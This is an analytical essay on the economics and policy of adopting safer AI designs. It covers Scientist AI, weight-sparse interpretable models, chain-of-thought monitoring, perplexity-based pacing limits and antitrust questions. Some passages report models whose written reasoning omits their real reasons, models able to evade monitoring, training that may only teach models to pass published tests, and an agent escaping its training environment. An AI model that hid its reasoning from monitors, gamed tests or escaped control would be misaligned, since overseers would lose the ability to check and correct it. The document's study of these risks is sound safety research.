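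Even an accurate guardrail would raise many false alarms. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It stops 99 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms is justified. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a related problem in a study of agents that carry out transactions, where blocking most of the unsafe steps did not reliably lead to the agent completing the task safely. Whether customers would accept such a guardrail depends on how often it is wrong, which LawZero has not yet measured.

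### Models that people can read

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks, so it is very hard to work out how the model does anything. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small transformers that OpenAI researchers trained with most of the weights at zero, leaving each neuron with only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the circuit, which is the smallest set of parts that can still do the task. One task was to close a quoted string in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

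The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers disabled only the parts in a circuit, the model became much worse at the task, which confirmed that it had been using them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked for explanations of single weights and found them for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

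This is solid experimental evidence, though only for small models. OpenAI's team had trouble keeping the models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while even a small version of Llama 3 has 8 billion. The team also estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. At the lower figure, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost $10 billion.

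Chips account for some of that penalty, because GPUs save little time when the zeros are scattered among the other weights. Weight-sparse models are therefore a better candidate for Hooker's hardware lottery than hybrids or state-space models. Even if a special chip made them ten times as efficient, though, ordinary models would still be 10 to 100 times more efficient.

A more basic objection is that knowing how a small model matches quotation marks is far from knowing whether a large one is deceiving its users. OpenAI's researchers have begun to address this by training a sparse model together with an existing ordinary one, adding "bridges" that make simple conversions between the two models' internal numbers at each layer. Researchers might then study the sparse model to learn what the ordinary one is doing. If this works at scale, it will mainly make the established design safer, and nobody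 will need to replace it.

### A safety advantage of current models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. When a calculation is too long for a single pass through the network, the model has to write intermediate results in this text and read them back on later passes. A person or another model can also read the text and notice, for example, that an agent is planning to cheat on a test. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which seldom publish papers together.

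The reasoning a model writes out does not always give its real reasons. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to exam questions and measured how often models mentioned a hint when they had changed their answer to match it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and they could follow a hint without much reasoning. The written reasoning is probably more reliable on tasks too hard to do without writing, because it has to contain more of the real work.

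*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways that monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail. The reasoning may leave out what the monitor needs, it may be too obscure to follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. In the paper's experiments, training led models to write reasoning from which a monitor could better predict their behavior, whether or not their reasoning had previously become less informative. It is not yet clear whether the gains last through further training. Recent models can also do more without writing anything down, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

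Other designs could remove the text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A list of 4,096 internal numbers, at 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. A model that passes such lists directly back to itself loses much less information between steps. Meta's researchers tried this in 2024 with a small model called Coconut, which did better than written reasoning on a test of logical planning but worse on school mathematics problems. People can't read its intermediate steps directly. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers who want to rely on monitoring must either keep models reasoning in readable text or train another model to translate their reasoning.

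Entrenchment could therefore help safety here. Developers have built their training methods, software and monitoring around models that reason in text, so they have a reason to tolerate some inefficiency. Economists would call the result excess inertia if internal reasoning were better overall, but comparing only speed and accuracy would leave out the loss of reasoning that people can read.

The protection is weak, however. Converting a trained model to a related design takes little compute, and a lab can do it without asking its customers, whose applications need only the final answer. In the switching inequality, B and c are small for this change. Reasoning can also become less readable without a design change, if training rewards short or obscure text. A lab that found internal reasoning clearly better would face few technical obstacles to adopting it.

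### Experiments, arguments and plans

| Design | What experiments support | What rests on argument | What is still a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Verified software has very few faults within the limits of its proofs | World models can be accurate enough for AI that acts among people | ARIA's eight security projects, and later work on physical systems |
| Scientist AI | Nothing yet for the complete system | A predictor trained this way will be honest and have no aims | Training at scale and use as a guardrail |
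| Weight-sparse models | Simple circuits in small models | Reading circuits would reveal dangerous behavior | Bridges to large models |
| Readable reasoning | It often helps monitors, omits some reasons, and responds to training | Models must write down the steps of hard tasks | Preserving it in future designs |

None of the three successors is yet a finished product that customers reject because of what they already own. Guaranteed safe AI has proved useful for software but not for general AI. Scientist AI, like the 432 when Morse wrote his evaluation, has a detailed design but no working system to measure. Weight-sparse models have been measured, and the results resemble the 432's, with a real advantage but a drawback that very few buyers would accept.

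## What would get a safer AI design adopted?

Even if LawZero or another developer finishes a safer design that works with today's chips and tools, AI companies might not adopt it. A faster model saves time and money for the company that pays for it, but much of the benefit of a safer model goes to other people, as with the safer security camera.

### Compatible and still not worth buying

The switching inequality counted only what the user who moves gains and loses. If e is the benefit to everyone else, there are two sums to work out:

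adopter's gain = q − (1 − k)B − c

society's gain = q + e − (1 − k)B − c

In this example, a design has a total benefit of 10, of which 1 goes to the adopter and 9 to outsiders. As before, the switching cost is 2 and the old standard's network benefit is 20.

| Converter | Adopter's gain | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (k = 1) | 1 − 0 − 2 = −1 | 10 − 0 − 2 = 8 |
| Preserves 70% (k = 0.7) | 1 − 6 − 2 = −7 | 10 − 6 − 2 = 2 |

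In the first row, society gains 8, but the adopter loses 1 despite keeping every benefit of the old standard. A better converter cannot fix this, because the converter is already perfect.

Something has to give the adopter a stake in the new design's benefit to outsiders. If the adopter had to pay for a share h of the harm that the design would prevent, it would switch once 1 + 9h exceeded 2, or h exceeded one-ninth. With the 70% converter, h would have to exceed seven-ninths. Compatibility therefore still matters a good deal, because it determines how large that share must be.

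The split between 1 and 9 is invented, and the real split depends on the danger. A company whose agent leaks its own customer records suffers much of the damage itself, so it has a reason to pay for CaMeL. If a company's model helped to cause a pandemic, most of the victims would have no connection to the company. Private demand is therefore probably weakest for protection against the largest harms.

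### What could speed a switch

Few companies would have to agree to a safer design, whereas MCP's maintainers have to persuade thousands of server operators. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all replied in agreement the same day. These four companies make ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, but they do not control Chinese developers or anybody who downloads an open model and changes it.

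Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its programming interface that July, whereas a nuclear plant runs for decades. A safer design that isn't ready for one generation of models can be tried in the next, but by then it must match a better competitor, as the 432 had to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. A design that needs two years to mature now has almost twice as much improvement to match.

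Coding agents have cut the cost of moving small software projects between chips to a few dollars, and they should also reduce the work of adapting applications to a new kind of model. That lowers c, but the adopter in the example would still lose money until c fell below 1.

Accidents can change what companies are willing to do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that after a series of such incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing well at practice tasks.

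Neither company responded by adopting a different kind of model. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and found that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. The natural remedy is to repair the faulty environments. Similarly, accidents at nuclear plants led to better light-water reactors or to no reactors at all.

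### What holds developers back

Competition is the obstacle developers complain about most. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, a phrase Huamani quotes from the lawsuit.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a pressure in the other direction. Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for some safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. In the example, this works if recruits and customers together add more than 1 unit to the adopter's gain. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is also "very real". The method also depends on job candidates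 being able to see and judge the practice, which is much easier with the use of outside evaluators than with a model's inner design.

Past investment puts the designs that differ most from today's at a disadvantage. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments that train a model to act. They would be little use for Scientist AI, which doesn't act, but a hybrid of attention and Mamba could use all of them.

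Customers become attached to the way a particular model behaves. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days and did not remove it for good until February 2026. They objected even though the two models were of broadly the same kind. Businesses have a more practical reason to resist, because they have written instructions and tests around one model's behavior and must check them all again when that behavior changes.

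Existing rules can also hinder adoption. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on the provider of such a model. An ordinary model trained with 2 × 10^23 operations is far below this threshold, but a weight-sparse model of the same ability would need at least 100 times as many, or 2 × 10^25, and would be above it. The company could ask the European Commission to set the presumption aside, but it would have to make that case only for the weight-sparse model, even though that is the one people can read.

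### Procurement and liability

A government can create demand for a safer design by buying it. The US Navy created demand for light-water reactors this way, though it wanted them for submarines, not for safer power stations. The British government is doing this on a small scale for CHERI.

The US Defense Department's experience with Ada, the language Intel chose for the 432, is less encouraging. Ada's built-in checks prevent many of the errors that C allows. The department began to require Ada for new software in the 1980s, and a law requiring it took effect in 1991, but the department dropped the requirement in 1997. Ada is still used in aircraft and railway systems, but commercial programmers stayed with C and C++. The department was a large enough customer to keep Ada in use, but it could not make Ada worthwhile for companies that sold nothing to it. A government that insists on safer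 AI agents could likewise end up with a special version that only its own offices use.

Liability directly changes h, the share of the harm that the adopter has to pay for. The EU's new product liability rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and they treat software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Makers can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defense is generous for AI, because even its makers understand it poorly. The Commission also dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

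American courts in many states ask a plaintiff who blames a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Nobody can point to Scientist AI as that alternative while it is only a plan. If somebody built a safer design that worked at a tolerable cost, developers who ignored it would run a greater legal risk, and that might be true even if the rest of the industry ignored it too. In 1932, an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply radios.

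Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. If an AI system caused $1 trillion of damage and its developer could pay at most $100 billion, the developer would bear a tenth of the harm even if it lost every case. That share is slightly less than the ninth needed to change the developer's decision in the example.

### Standards and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows one of their official standards is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards are voluntary, but following them is much easier than proving compliance some other way, so the methods they describe are likely to become the normal ones.

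In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to apply them from December 2027 for most of these uses and from August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The delay shows how hard it is to define good practice in a field that changes every few months. It also leaves time to write standards that specify results instead of methods. A standard requiring that an agent never send private data to an unauthorized person would let CaMeL compete with other approaches. A standard requiring companies to train their models to ignore suspicious text would make the weaker defense official.

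A standard of this kind needs a reliable test, and only some dangers have one. For example, engineers can count how many planted instructions get through to an agent. But Cotra writes that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the companies' published tests. She worries that plans to verify and audit safety claims are premature while companies make few claims precise enough to check.

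Cotra's argument supports rules that produce evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Amodei wants legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, as well as limits on speed. None of these measures requires a particular design, so a law built on them would leave room for a successor. But it would do little to make a developer choose one unless the evaluators' reports embarrassed the developer or alarmed its customers.

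### Public money for alternatives

In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 unit is enough to make the adopter switch, and society gets 8 units in return. In Arthur's model, the subsidy needed to rescue a losing technology grows with the leader's installed base, which is a reason to pay it early.

But a government can only subsidize the adoption of a design that exists, so for now its money is more useful for finding out which of the proposed designs work. ARIA's £59 million is enough for tools and prototypes, but not for a single large weight-sparse model, which could cost $10 billion to train. Small and medium experiments are affordable, and their results would be valuable even if the designs did poorly. Customers, courts and regulators would learn more from a fair, fully published comparison between Scientist AI and an ordinary model of the same size than from another position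 paper.

No commercial developer has much reason to pay for such a test. If the design fails, the developer has wasted the money, and if it succeeds, rivals can read the results.

### Can developers agree to hold back?

An agreement among developers to adopt the fully compatible design together reduces only the losses that come from competition. If competition causes none of the loss, each developer still gains 1 unit and loses 2. Suppose instead that 1.5 of the 2 units is business that a developer loses to its rivals while it retrains its models. If everyone switches at the same time, nobody loses that business, so each developer loses only 0.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead.

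OpenAI's leaders make this kind of argument. The company described its September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost", though it did not tell Constantin's readers how large the loss was. It wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The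 first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the post does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln p

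perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. The tester measures perplexity after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from large amounts of text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

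A limit on loss doesn't account for what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 凤凰网 reports, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point with GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about equal but whose scores were 22 points apart. Pachocki himself had already listed this problem.

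A developer could also raise a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, though it may be as capable as before. A smaller change would be harder to spot. If the model with a perplexity of 4 gave a probability of one in a million to 1% of the correct tokens, its loss would rise from 1.39 to 1.51 and its perplexity to about 4.5.

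Kaplan's last objection is the most directly relevant to safety. If developers are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

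Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still think developers should adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. But they warn that researchers will keep finding better training methods while the limit holds. If methods become twice as efficient every year, a developer that waits two years can then train as though it had four times as many chips, so part of the delay disappears as soon as somebody lifts or breaks the limit. They also think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

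A limit like this might help safer designs more through its first condition than through the delay. If developers could exceed the limit only while people could still monitor their models, readable reasoning would become commercially valuable, because a lab that gave it up would lose permission to train a larger model. Weight-sparse models would gain for the same reason. The agreement would move part of e into q in the switching inequality.

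Basing the rule on perplexity could put other designs at a disadvantage. Larsen and colleagues ask how the rule would treat a model trained to do something other than predict the next token, such as a diffusion model. Scientist AI could fare worst, because its safety case depends on predicting as accurately as possible. A cap on accurate prediction could block it sooner than it would block an agent that gained its abilities through reinforcement learning.

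### The antitrust dispute

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break the law. On 18 September 2026, less than a week after the exchange between Amodei and the other leaders, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani, they argue that an agreed slowdown reduces the value of what subscribers pay for. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for rules.

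Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that the companies did not need to wait for one. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while also lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside the government also object. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks.

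Lawyers are mostly less worried about antitrust law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether safety agreements need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. However, Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favor a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security.

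One of the Chamber's experts objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider the argument. A developer that relied on safety to defend an agreed slowdown would have to explain why its case was different.

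The risk depends on what the companies agree about. A limit on how capable their models may become resembles a limit on output, while a shared technical standard is a much more familiar kind of cooperation. Competitors already maintain MCP together through a foundation. If they agreed on a common way to label data, CaMeL would become far more useful and customers would lose nothing. Another of the experts pointed out that even standards need scrutiny, because industries have long set anticompetitive ones in the name of safety.

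### The danger of choosing too early

If developers will not adopt a safer design and cannot easily agree on one, a government could require one, but the 432 shows how that might go wrong. In 1982, an official who wanted secure computers could have justified requiring the 432 by citing Applegate and Coates's mostly favorable assessment of it as a military computer. Contractors would then have had to build on a slow processor, and Intel would have had less reason to fix it.

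The US government made such a choice in computer networking. In the 1980s, the TCP/IP protocols already connected research networks, while international committees were developing a more complete set called OSI. From August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for OSI when they bought new network systems. OSI products came late and cost more, agencies kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. The policy did little harm, mainly because agencies could buy both.

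How sure should a government be before it orders a change? Suppose a design has a probability p of working. If it works, everyone gains 8, and if it fails, everyone loses 12. Ordering the change now gives an average of

8p − 12(1 − p)

A trial would show which it is, but the delay would lose a quarter of the gain, so the expected gain from waiting is 6p. Ordering the change now is better only if p is above 12/14, or about 86%. For every design proposed as a successor to today's models, p is well below that.

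The calculation leaves out the risk of a disaster during the trial. Suppose a year's wait carried even a 5% chance of a disaster that would do 100 units of harm and that the new design would have prevented. The average loss from delay would then rise by 5p, and ordering the change would be better once p passed 12/19, or about 63%. People who think the danger is close, as Amodei and Larsen and colleagues do, so have a reason to act on weaker evidence. But urgency strengthens the case for a new design only if the design has a fair chance of working. It strengthens the case for a slowdown just as much, and a slowdown doesn't require anyone to guess which design will turn out best.

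A law is also harder to correct than a purchase. The expert who preferred guidance to an exemption told the Chamber that Congress might write rules into law that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas an agency can withdraw its guidance. Governments can limit the damage by giving a requirement an end date, applying it first to a few uses, and accepting any design that passes the same test. For example, a rule that AI agents handling medical records must block a stated share of planted instructions would favor CaMeL today but still allow a better design to replace it.
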